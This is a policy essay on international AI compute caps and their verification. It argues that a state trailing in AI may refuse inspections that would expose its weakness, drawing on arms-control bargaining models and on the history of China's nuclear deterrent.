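# Why a state that trails in AI may refuse inspections that would show how far behind it is

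## Caps on AI, the checks they need, and the state that is behind

An international cap on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreed limit on how far states may develop the technology. No such cap exists, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts pair the cap with monitoring, meaning all the ways the parties collect information on whether everyone complies. A state that lets a rival check its compliance also lets the rival see how capable it is. A state that is behind may find that dangerous, because rivals' uncertainty about its strength may be part of what protects it. On this argument, the inspections alone could lead such a state to reject an agreement it would otherwise want.

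Here, the leading state is the one with more AI capability or computing power, and the trailing state is the other. At the end of 2026 the United States leads, and China is the usual example of a trailing state. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two countries have no binding cap on AI and no arrangement for verifying one. The AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026 has no verification attached, as the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks (2026) pointed out. In November 2026 their leaders reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

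Most other countries are much further behind. In May 2025, by Epoch AI's count, all countries other than the United States and China together had about a tenth of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in supercomputing, played marginal roles. Conclusions about a strong runner-up may not apply to a country with hardly anything to inspect.

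### Why drafters fix on compute

Compute means the specialised chips, and the processing they do, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the stage in which a computer adjusts a model's internal settings, over and over, until the outputs improve. Its usual measure is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The total for a training run is a simple product:

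training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Analysts often use the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, as a yardstick. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a numerical precision common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At that practical rate, a thousand H100s need about 23 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Progress in AI also comes from better algorithms, but chips are easier to track, since anyone can carry an algorithm out of a building on a memory stick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, considers its limits practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised and the most advanced work takes thousands of them. The chips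 also depend on very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced logic chips. With so few suppliers to monitor, a treaty body could in principle follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

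Compute is only a proxy for what an AI system can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a cap that looks safe when it is signed may not stay safe. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which would make verification more intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a dangerous system that needs fewer chips fits into a smaller building, and they expect the search for hidden buildings to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

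### Forms of cap

A cap may limit the size of any single training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar numerical limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. To stop anyone from secretly carrying out a forbidden run, Scher and colleagues would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by the arithmetic above, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

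Negotiators could instead cap a country's whole stock of AI chips, or the size of its data centres. Wasil and colleagues name two violations that monitors would have to catch, oversized data centres and oversized training runs. Caps on national chip stocks have had less attention. The closest measure in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is a limit on chip production, which only two of them include.

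Under a freeze, the parties stop roughly where they are. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this because its ceiling is below models that already exist. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, says China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. That outcome is lock-in, in which an agreement keeps a state in an inferior position by stopping it from catching up. Fear of lock-in alone could explain a refusal, whatever inspectors might see.

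Two states might also agree on a ratio between the numbers of chips they hold. The United States, Britain and Japan did this for battleship tonnage at Washington in 1922, settling on 5:5:3. Koopmanschap and Barten list no ratio among the measures in the eight AI proposals. A ratio would be the most revealing cap to check, because inspectors would need to know how many chips each side has. To check a ceiling, they need to know only whether a state is above it.

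### What monitors can learn

Rivals would not trust each other to comply. If the forbidden AI also brings military or commercial power, a state that trains it in secret gains a lead while the other holds back, and both governments know this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean the processes and tools that raise one party's confidence that the other is complying, mostly by detecting violations. Wasil and colleagues add that detection should happen before the violator gains any meaningful advantage.

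Some of this checking can be done through unilateral monitoring, in which a state learns about a rival without the rival's permission or help. Satellites detect cooling equipment and waste heat, customs and bank records show large purchases of chips, and spies and whistleblowers report from inside. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellite images also don't show what a facility's chips are computing.

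Cooperative monitoring covers what a state can learn about a rival only with the rival's permission. The rival may declare its facilities, accept devices inside its data centres, or admit inspectors. Inspection is the part of this monitoring that takes place on site. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the technical methods needed years of research, and that physical access could often substitute for them. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still described the mechanisms as uneven in maturity and in need of testing. An agreement signed soon would probably rely heavily on inspectors visiting data centres.

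The people checking a state's compliance could learn three separate things. The first is whether the state is keeping to the limit, ideally as a bare yes or no. The second is how strong the state is, including how many chips it has, how good they are, and perhaps how advanced its models and methods are. The third is where its facilities are, which matters to anyone who might want to sabotage or bomb them. The method of checking affects how much of each a state gives away. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that would attest to its own position by how long it takes to answer servers around the world, which might reveal only its general location. By contrast, an inspector who counts the chips in a hall learns which building they are in and how many there are.

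Compliance and strength are hard to separate in practice, even under a ceiling on single runs, where the size of a country's total stock is not what the treaty limits. The reason lies in how the check works. Scher and Thiergart start by locating the chips. The data centre then keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose a state has N chips, each performing s operations a second, over a period of T seconds. Write V for the operations that inspectors have confirmed as permitted, and L for the ceiling. The state is in the clear if

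N × s × T − V < L

An inspector needs N to work out the left-hand side, unless a trusted device does the calculation and reports only the result. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, thirteen times a ceiling of 10²⁴, so their owner has to account for more than nine-tenths of those operations. A state with very few chips can comply more easily. It can set V at zero, keep no register, and show that N is small, but this would also reveal its weakness.

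### The argument in four premises

People who draft AI treaties know that monitoring leaks. Scher and colleagues name the risk to sensitive information as a cost of their own proposal, and Wasil and colleagues expect that some governments may find on-site inspections intrusive. War on the Rocks counts states' willingness to disclose their capabilities among the difficulties of arms control for AI. A leading state might share all of these worries, since it has the most secrets to lose. The argument about the trailing state is narrower, and it runs as follows:

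1. Doubt about a weak state's strength restrains its rival.
2. Monitoring removes the doubt.
3. The rival can use what it learns against the weak state.
4. The weak state foresees this and refuses the monitoring, and with it the cap.

The danger that inspections pose to a trailing state depends on how its actual strength compares with its rival's estimate, not just on how far behind it is. Exposure is the disclosure, through monitoring, that a state is weaker than its rival had reason to think. Suppose analysts in the leading state estimate that the trailing state has between one and three million H100-equivalents. If it has one million, an accurate inspection exposes it by ruling out the two million more that it might have had. If it has three million, the same inspection helps it by ruling out the lower figures. If the analysts already knew that it had one million, the inspection changes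 nothing, even though the state is just as far behind as in the first case.

Each premise can also fail separately. Doubt restrains a rival only if the thing in doubt could hurt it, which is easy to believe of hidden missiles but less obvious for racks of chips. Monitoring can remove only the doubt that satellites, customs records and spies have left. The new knowledge does harm only if it leads the rival to do something it would not otherwise have risked, such as attacking, making a threat or taking a harder line in negotiations. The last premise concerns what governments notice and how they weigh it. Leaders might see the danger and sign anyway because they want the cap badly enough, or they might refuse for fear of lock-in and give exposure little thought. The following sections test each premise in turn, starting with the theory of how a state can lose when a rival learns more about it.

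## How monitoring can make the monitored state less safe

An arms race can leave two states poorer, with about the same balance of power as before. Both would do better to agree to keep that balance and save the money. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, so the savings could be large, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain this with a model of bargaining between two states.

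Coe and Vaynman argue that states turn inspectors away because inspectors who check compliance also see things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. Under this transparency–security tradeoff, monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also give the monitoring side a military advantage. In their model, the tradeoff can lead a state to refuse inspections even though it would have kept to the limit with inspectors there. Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the familiar explanation for why states don't agree to limit arms, can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove it isn't arming can let the other side come and look. With enough inspectors, the other side would catch any cheating at once and could respond, so neither side would need to trust the other.

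### The game

State B might arm, and state A wants to make sure that B doesn't. The two also disagree over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. The model represents it as a pie of size 1, which they divide afresh in every period. Later periods count for less. A payoff one period away is worth only δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is a number below 1, so all the pies together are worth 1/(1 − δ). Each period runs like this:

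1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the pie.
2. B chooses to be open or closed to monitoring.
3. B accepts the offer or rejects it. A rejection ends the game in conflict.
4. If B has accepted, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
5. If the investment succeeds, both sides know it immediately, because new weapons win B nothing in bargaining unless A knows about them. If it fails, A may or may not detect the attempt before the next period starts.

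While B is closed, A's chance of detecting a failed attempt depends on A's satellites, spies and intercepted messages. While B is open, that chance, called t for transparency, is at least as high. In the model, A never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because A might punish B even when B kept to the limit.

The costly action could be an invasion, a limited strike, help for a coup, sanctions, or a build-up of A's own arms. The model treats them all alike, as ways for A to protect its advantage, so "conflict" here includes an arms race without any fighting.

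The value of conflict to each side depends on B's condition when it starts. B(armed) is the value to B if it has new weapons, B(closed) is the value if it has none and is closed to monitoring, and B(open) is the value if it has none and is open to monitoring. B(armed) is the highest of the three, and B(open) is no higher than B(closed). The order is reversed for A, so A(open) is at least as high as A(closed). The tradeoff comes from the gap between open and closed. It would disappear if monitoring showed A only whether B was arming and did nothing to improve A's prospects in a conflict.

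Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either accepts this or starts a conflict. A already expects B to arm, so staying closed doesn't conceal that. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that B keeps monitors out only to protect its prospects in conflict. If B opened up, A would attack or offer it less.

### Two requirements that a deal must meet

In a deal, B promises not to arm, and in return A gives B a larger share of what they are bargaining over. The resources they save by avoiding arming and conflict make this possible.

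A deal that lets B stay closed to inspectors exists if A's unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to B's temptation to cheat (Corollary 1). Such a deal suits large warships, which take years to build and are easy to recognize, but not cyber weapons. The limit also affects how much monitoring is needed. A state that knows how to build nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring if the limit is zero than if it is a hundred, because a few secret weapons change the balance much more when the state is supposed to have none.

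If unilateral monitoring falls short, B has to open up, and the deal must satisfy the two inequalities of Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3. They need a little more notation. A(no deal) and B(no deal) are what the two sides expect if they go back to having no agreement. A(caught) and B(caught) are what they expect after A catches B cheating. If A would rather fight while B is still open than go back to having no agreement, these equal A(open) and B(open). Otherwise they equal the no-deal values. S is what the two sides together would lose if the deal broke down, 1/(1 − δ) − A(caught) − B(caught). The first inequality is

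δ × [λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ × [B(armed) − B(caught)] − k

The left side is the most A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. B loses it if it succeeds in arming, because A then knows, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost. B keeps its promise only if the left side is at least as large as the right, which requires t to be high enough. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

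The second inequality is

1 + δ × A(open) + δ × [λ × B(armed) + (1 − λ) × B(no deal)] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

This condition covers open violations of the deal. A can attack at the start of the next period, while B is still open. B can expel the monitors and arm in plain view. The 1 at the front is the current period's pie, which A and B have already divided by the time B can do this. If the left side is larger than everything there is to share, no division can keep both sides in the deal. A(open) rises with t wherever monitoring exposes something useful, so this condition sets a maximum for t, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. A can't credibly promise B that it won't use what it learns.

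If a state can't monitor its rival well enough on its own, a deal is possible only when the least inspection (t) that would prove compliance is no more than the monitored state (B) can safely allow (Corollary 3).

Corollary 2 covers the case with no tradeoff, where openness does not improve A's prospects in conflict. A deal is then always possible, however much B could gain by arming and however slowly A would respond. If A can see everything, B's cheating leads to the same outcome as having no agreement, because B arms, A knows, and A responds at the same speed. Signing therefore worsens neither side's military position, and both save money while the deal lasts. Since B strictly prefers the deal, it can hold with somewhat less than perfect monitoring.

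That argument assumes that monitoring, if extensive enough, could catch everything. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that no inspections before the 2003 war could have proved that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, watching every possible site all the time, could have proved it for far less than the war cost. Their reply is persuasive for a defeated country whose government could be pressed by outsiders to admit inspectors. It is less persuasive for activities that inspectors might never locate.

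Coe and Vaynman compare their predictions with Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The interwar years offer the clearest contrast. The powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but agreed on no limits for aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon turn out bombers. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman consider whether governments were simply trying to ban offensive weapons, and find little sign of it in the documents. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and they conclude that the tradeoff caused a substantial share of all failures to control arms. But the 40% figure measures how large the races were, and some of that spending would have gone ahead for other reasons even if inspections had been harmless, so it doesn't establish their conclusion.

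### Secrets in the same place as the weapons

How fast A's advantage grows with t depends largely on what else the monitors can see. Coe and Vaynman call secrets "colocated" with the capability being limited when the same visits would expose both. They compare two possible bans on nuclear activity. One would stop states from producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Inspectors would visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are few and large and work slowly. The other would allow the material but forbid turning it into weapons. That work is small-scale and quick, and a state can pass it off as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. The second ban would therefore expose far more at the same value of t. The nuclear deal with Iran follows this pattern, with extensive monitoring at reactors and centrifuge plants but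 none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

How much an inspection reveals also depends on the kind of state. Inspectors find little that is new where civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on the economy and the army. But if the military runs the sites and the government controls the press, a visit may reveal the condition of other forces, the extent of corruption, or discontent among officers. In Iraq, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it meant learning how to reach him.

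A host government can keep some secrets located alongside what is being monitored out of view, as Vaynman explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). It can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but it can't stop the inspector from turning round or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera has a known field of view and resolution, but the host gains from such a device only if it can confirm that the device collects no more than the two sides agreed, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. To provide this, the monitoring side may have to explain how its equipment works, which could reveal secrets of its own.

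No device can protect a state when the information that proves its compliance is also the information that would harm it. If inspectors must confirm that certain bases hold no banned missiles, they need to know where the bases are, and an enemy could use the same list to choose targets. A cap on AI that required inspectors to know a country's total number of chips would have the same problem.

Satellites can ease the tradeoff by revealing secrets before inspectors do. If anyone can already find a base in commercial images, an inspector's arrival at the gate doesn't give away its location.

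In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look for the technologies where the tradeoff is worst. They rate 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to search more closely when the two uses look alike, and they see more in the process when the technology is widespread, including how much a country could produce in a future war. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and find that agreements failed for almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons.

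Vaynman and Volpe's data don't test whether AI chips fall in the dead zone, though the chips seem like obvious candidates. The data leave out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of what they left out would be hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no agreements limit it. They don't count this as evidence for their theory, because states have had little reason to want such limits. A state that did want a cap on AI would be in a situation their data don't cover.

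### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Let δ be 0.9, so that all the pies together are worth 10. Arming costs 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.2. While B is closed, A detects a failed attempt with probability 0.2. Conflict is then worth 6 to A and 3.5 to B, so it destroys 0.5 of the total. A newly armed B would get 6 from conflict.

Without a deal, B has reason to arm, since its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × (6 − 3.5) = 0.45 and the cost is 0.2. A won't accept this, because peace while B kept trying to arm would leave only 10 − 0.2/0.28, or about 9.29, for the two to share. That is less than the 9.5 they could get in total by fighting, 6 for A and 3.5 for B. A therefore starts a conflict, or a race.

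A closed deal would avoid this, but B would cheat on it. With a detection chance of 0.2, the left side of the first inequality is 0.9 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.162, which is less than the right side, 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25.

Suppose B becomes more transparent, which raises the detection chance from 0.2 to t and moves a × (t − 0.2) of conflict value from B to A. Here a is the conflict value B loses per unit increase in the detection chance. If a is zero, there is no tradeoff, and a deal works whenever t is at least 0.44.

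If a is above zero, A's temptation to attack comes in. By expelling the monitors and arming openly, B can secure

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 3.78

Any deal has to give B at least 3.78 of the 10, which leaves A with at most 6.22. If A attacks while B is open, A gets 6 + a(t − 0.2). The deal is therefore safe for B only if a(t − 0.2) is no more than about 0.22.

| a | Least t that proves compliance | Greatest t that is safe for B | Is there a deal? |
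|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Only at this one value of t |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.48 | No |

Negotiators have plenty of room to reach a deal when a is 0.3, but none when a is 0.8. If t is 0.48, B does better by arming in secret. If t is 0.61, B would comply, but A could get 6.33 by attacking and at most 6.22 by keeping the deal. B foresees this and refuses inspections.

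The minimum t rises with a. When openness improves A's prospects in conflict, A demands a larger share to keep the deal, which leaves less for B. Arming then becomes more attractive to B, so deterring it takes closer monitoring. Comparing the minimum of 0.44 from the case without exposure with the maximum of 0.48 would lead to the wrong conclusion that a deal is still possible when a is 0.8.

### Whether the weaker state loses more

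So far the model has assumed that B might arm, but not that B is the weaker state. Making B weaker doesn't by itself make a deal harder. If one point of conflict value moves from B to A in each of B's conditions, conflict is worth 7 to A and 2.5 to B while B is closed, and 5 to B once it is newly armed. The limits on t in the table stay the same. A weaker B gets a smaller share with or without an agreement, but it gains as much as before from arming, and being open is no riskier for it.

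The argument about trailing states therefore needs a further claim, that a is larger for a state whose weakness is hidden. This is easy to believe in some cases. In the early 1930s, for example, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would show how far its stocks of war material had run down. But a state can also have a large a because it is ahead, since it has more advanced designs and production methods worth stealing. During the talks on the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, American officials decided they couldn't accept their own proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology.

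The appendix extends the model to two states that can each arm and each allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal fails if the tradeoff between transparency and security is too severe for either state. The leading state's fear of espionage could therefore block a cap that the trailing state was ready to accept.

The fear of lock-in also matters little in the model, because A can always compensate B out of what the two save. A state with much to gain from arming asks for a larger share. This follows from the assumption that the disputed good is divisible and that either side will trade arms for more of it. If nothing A could offer would make up for staying behind in AI, B might refuse a cap even with no secrets at stake.

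### What the rival knows at the start

In the model, A knows B's strength from the beginning. All the values of conflict are common knowledge, meaning both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. A can be unsure only about whether B has just invested in arms. When B opens up, A gains a military advantage whose size both sides knew in advance, but it doesn't learn that it had overestimated B. For example, even if A had already counted B's missiles correctly, it could still benefit from an inspector's report on the gaps in B's radar cover.

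An inspection can also harm B by revealing that it is weak, even if it reveals no new targets. Suppose A thinks conflict is equally likely to bring it 5.5 or 6.5, depending on B's strength, which averages to 6, as in the example. An inspection that shows B is weak raises A's estimate to 6.5. A deal may still be possible, since the one-point shift above left room for one, but A will insist on better terms. Whether B should refuse the inspection depends on how much B gained from A's mistaken estimate. Working that out would require a model in which A is unsure of B's strength and revises its estimate as it learns.

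In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitored state, B, can also reverse its openness. The payoffs from conflict depend on whether B is currently open, so B can restore its old position by expelling the monitors. This assumption fits information that goes stale, such as the locations of mobile launchers. It fits an inventory less well, because the monitoring state, A, still has the figures after the inspectors leave. When the information lasts, B has to decide before the first visit whether to accept monitoring.

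Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring can never improve B's prospects in a conflict, which affects the whole argument about hidden weakness. In a footnote they reason that a state would reveal any helpful information even without an agreement. This is partly true, since states do display their strength in military parades, but the other side has to believe what it is shown or told. A government with three million chips may be unable to convince anyone that it has them until outsiders count them. The model leaves out states that an inspection would help in this way.

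Taken literally, the footnote also implies that secrecy has little value. If states always disclosed good news, a rival could treat silence as a sign of weakness, and inspectors would have little left to expose. Silence is ambiguous only if strong states sometimes keep quiet too, and they may have reason to. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev in which a state conceals its strength, even at the risk of war, because its opponent would otherwise take effective countermeasures. A rival could then mistake a weak state's silence for a strong state's, but monitoring would also harm some strong states.

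Vaynman (2026) returns to arms control in *Enemies in Agreement*, whose opening chapter counts about 225 agreements since 1713. The book keeps the earlier idea that monitoring can harm a state by revealing its vulnerabilities, and adds uncertainty about whether a rival wants to cheat, which can follow a change of leaders or domestic unrest. This uncertainty leads states that used to cooperate informally to hedge with written agreements and light monitoring. States that had expected deception become willing to risk a deal because the rival may now mean to keep it, but only with intrusive monitoring. Political upheaval could therefore lead hostile states to negotiate just when an agreement would expose them most. However, Vaynman's account concerns uncertainty about a rival's intentions, while a trailing state that relies on secrecy needs its rival to be uncertain about its strength.

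## How doubt about a small nuclear force can deter an attack

Strategists who study how doubt can protect a state have looked most closely at small nuclear arsenals. A state with few nuclear weapons may face a rival that, in theory, has enough accurate missiles to destroy them all. The rival may still hold back if it can't be sure of destroying every one. It may not know how many weapons there are or where they are, and an inspector could reveal either.

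### Two standards for a deterrent

In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013), a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, contrasts two standards that a nuclear force might meet. The stricter is assured retaliation. A state has it if some of its weapons would survive, and it would use them, even after an attack that came without warning while its forces were at ordinary peacetime readiness. A state can reach this standard in four ways:

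- It can build so many weapons that losing most of them doesn't matter.
- It can keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times.
- It can keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning of an attack, at the risk of launching on a false alarm.
- It can keep truck-mounted missiles moving at random, which is very hard in practice.

First-strike uncertainty, a looser standard than assured retaliation, is an attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike. Wu treats it as the chance that an attacker would suffer nuclear retaliation. For China, this chance was just above zero after its first nuclear test in 1964 and would be 100% under assured retaliation. The level that deters an attack is somewhere in between.

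Even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, reckoned that believing there was a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Soviet Union, although the Europeans needed 95% to feel reassured. McGeorge Bundy, who had advised two American presidents on national security, thought that an attacker would need to destroy very nearly all of the other side's weapons to be safe.

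By Wu's account, China in 2013 met none of the four conditions for assured retaliation. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines. In peacetime it kept its mobile missiles in underground shelters and stored almost all the warheads elsewhere. It planned to join the warheads to the missiles and disperse the missiles if an attack seemed to be coming. China's leaders could have put the force on alert, but they cared more about political control of the weapons. Wu concludes that they considered uncertain retaliation sufficient.

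Cunningham and Fravel (2015) interpret the same force differently. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, they argue that since 1964 China has wanted weapons that could survive a first strike and then do unacceptable damage, but that it did not seem close to having them until the mid-2000s. On this reading, China relied on secrecy because it lacked such weapons. Wu agrees that China kept trying to make its force more survivable, so the disagreement is mostly about how satisfied its leaders were with that force in the meantime.

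### An example with twenty missiles

Suppose a state has 20 missiles, and an attacker expects to destroy each of them with probability 0.9. If success against one missile doesn't depend on success against the others, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Suppose the attacker also thinks there is a 50% chance that the state has 10 more missiles at sites the attacker doesn't know about. Those missiles would survive, so the attack can destroy the whole force only if they don't exist. This halves the chance of complete success to about 6%.

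Inspectors now confirm that there are only 20 missiles and record where each one is, so that every strike succeeds with probability 0.97. The chance of destroying them all rises to 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The table separates the effect of knowing how many missiles there are from the effect of knowing where they are.

| What the inspection discloses | Calculation | Chance of destroying every missile |
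|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ | 6% |
| Only that there are no extra missiles | 0.9²⁰ | 12% |
| Only the exact sites of the 20 | 0.5 × 0.97²⁰ | 27% |
| Both | 0.97²⁰ | 54% |

Disclosing the number of missiles doubles the attacker's chance of success, and disclosing their sites multiplies it by about 4.5. The sites have the larger effect only because of the odds chosen here. If the attacker had thought the extra missiles 90% likely to exist, disclosing a number that ruled them out would have multiplied its chance by ten.

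Disclosing the missiles' sites can harm even a state that would gain from disclosing their number. Suppose the 10 extra missiles do exist. An inspection that revealed only the total of 30 would help their owner, because the attacker's chance of complete success would drop from 6% to zero. But if the inspection also revealed all 30 sites, and each strike again succeeded with probability 0.97, that chance would rise to 40%.

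If the state with 20 missiles later expelled the inspectors and moved its launchers, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 54% to 12%, but not to 6%, because the attacker would still know how many missiles the state had.

The assumption that strikes succeed or fail independently is strong, because an attacker's intelligence might be good everywhere or bad everywhere. Suppose each strike succeeds with probability 0.99 if the intelligence is good and 0.81 if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 0.9, but the chance of destroying all 20 missiles is 42%, compared with 12% if strikes are independent. An attacker that knows only the average can't tell which of these chances it has.

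Even after the full inspection, at least one missile survives 46% of the time. If Healey's 5% is about right, that is still far more than enough to deter an attack. To get the chance of retaliation down to 5%, the attacker would need each strike to succeed 99.7% of the time. So although the inspection has made the attacker nine times as likely to destroy every missile, it may not have changed the decision whether to attack.

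### The Soviet threat of 1969

Wu tries to find how much doubt deters an attack by working out when foreign leaders, and then Chinese leaders, came to believe that China could retaliate. The weapons China had on those dates indicate what each side considered enough.

China's first nuclear weapons were hard to use. In 1965 it dropped a bomb from an H-6, a Chinese version of a Soviet medium bomber. The H-6 could in theory reach Moscow on a one-way flight, but it was slow and easy for radar to find. The DF-2A missile, which China tested with a live warhead in 1966, had a range of 1,250 kilometres. Its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long, so a crew had to launch within hours of fuelling.

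In 1969, when Soviet and Chinese forces clashed along their border, the Soviet leadership seriously considered a nuclear attack on China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, called for unrestricted use of nuclear weapons. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. American intelligence then detected a stand-down of the Soviet air force in the Far East, which lets all aircraft reach high readiness together. Articles in *Pravda* and a London newspaper hinted at nuclear war.

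China took the threats seriously. Most of its top leaders left Beijing, and on 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all the armed forces on alert. As of 2013, this was the only time China had alerted its nuclear forces. Premier Zhou Enlai had told his Soviet counterpart in September that China would resist a preventive war "to the end", but did not mention nuclear retaliation. By Wu's count, the Chinese nuclear force then had two H-6 bombers and a small number of missiles. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, recalled that Moscow didn't fear them.

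Wu uses the crisis as an example of too little uncertainty. China's weapons created some doubt, but not enough to stop the Soviet Union from threatening to use its own. Secrecy may also have been less useful against the Soviets. Their engineers had supplied the bomber's design and an earlier missile from which China's was derived, so Moscow probably had a good idea of both weapons' limits.

Yet the Soviet Union did not attack. According to Shevchenko, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov explained in 1970 that a large nuclear strike would mean world war and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Wu argues that China's plans for a "people's war", which relied on its territory and population, prevented the strike. If he is right, a state can be safe even when its rival has correctly judged its nuclear force to be weak.

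### Ten years of overestimation

American officials also thought they could disarm China. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told colleagues that the United States had some ability to do so, but could not disarm the Soviet Union. Opinions changed after China began deploying the DF-3 missile that year. It could travel 2,650 kilometres, stay fuelled for longer, and launch without a fixed facility.

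The DF-3 was still a poor weapon by superpower standards. It took at least four hours to prepare, it travelled with many service trucks, and China had only about 25 of them in the mid-1970s. But in 1974 American intelligence estimated that China had a modest but credible ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union, and attributed this to concealment, mobility and protected sites. Wu infers that the Soviet Union reached the same view at about the same time. His evidence is weaker here, because he has no internal Soviet estimates and relies on a 1994 article by a Russian military academic.

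China's own leaders didn't share this confidence for another ten years. In the mid-1970s most missile regiments couldn't launch without technicians from the defence industry or the test ranges, and Zhou warned that the force could become an "empty shell". A unit first launched a missile without outside help in 1977. Until about 1980 the force also lost half of every year to what its officers called a hibernation period, when experienced soldiers had left and new recruits couldn't yet operate the missiles. The force took up combat duty in 1984, and Wu dates the leaders' confidence from then.

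This gap is the best evidence in Wu's history for the argument about exposure. Foreign analysts could see that China had deployed missiles, but they had trouble finding out whether the crews could fire them, and they assumed that the missiles worked. An inspector who watched a regiment train in 1975 might have learned otherwise without seeing a secret site or counting the force. That could have been more useful to an attacker than knowing how many missiles China had or where they were, since an attacker doesn't need to destroy missiles that nobody can launch.

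The history also suggests that a weak state has to show a rival that its weapons exist, because the rival must be sure of that before it can worry about missing some in an attack. Wu advises new nuclear states to demonstrate that they can explode a device and launch a missile, and then to build mobile missiles and hide them. According to Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum*, the Chinese government wants American decision-makers to recognize that its deterrent is credible.

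Wu thinks the overestimate made both sides more cautious. However, a rival that assumes the worst may build more weapons, leaving a weak state that hides its weakness even further behind. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) reports that the secrecy around China's recent nuclear build-up has made other states more anxious, and warns of a global arms race.

### Modelling attacks in 1984, 2000 and 2010

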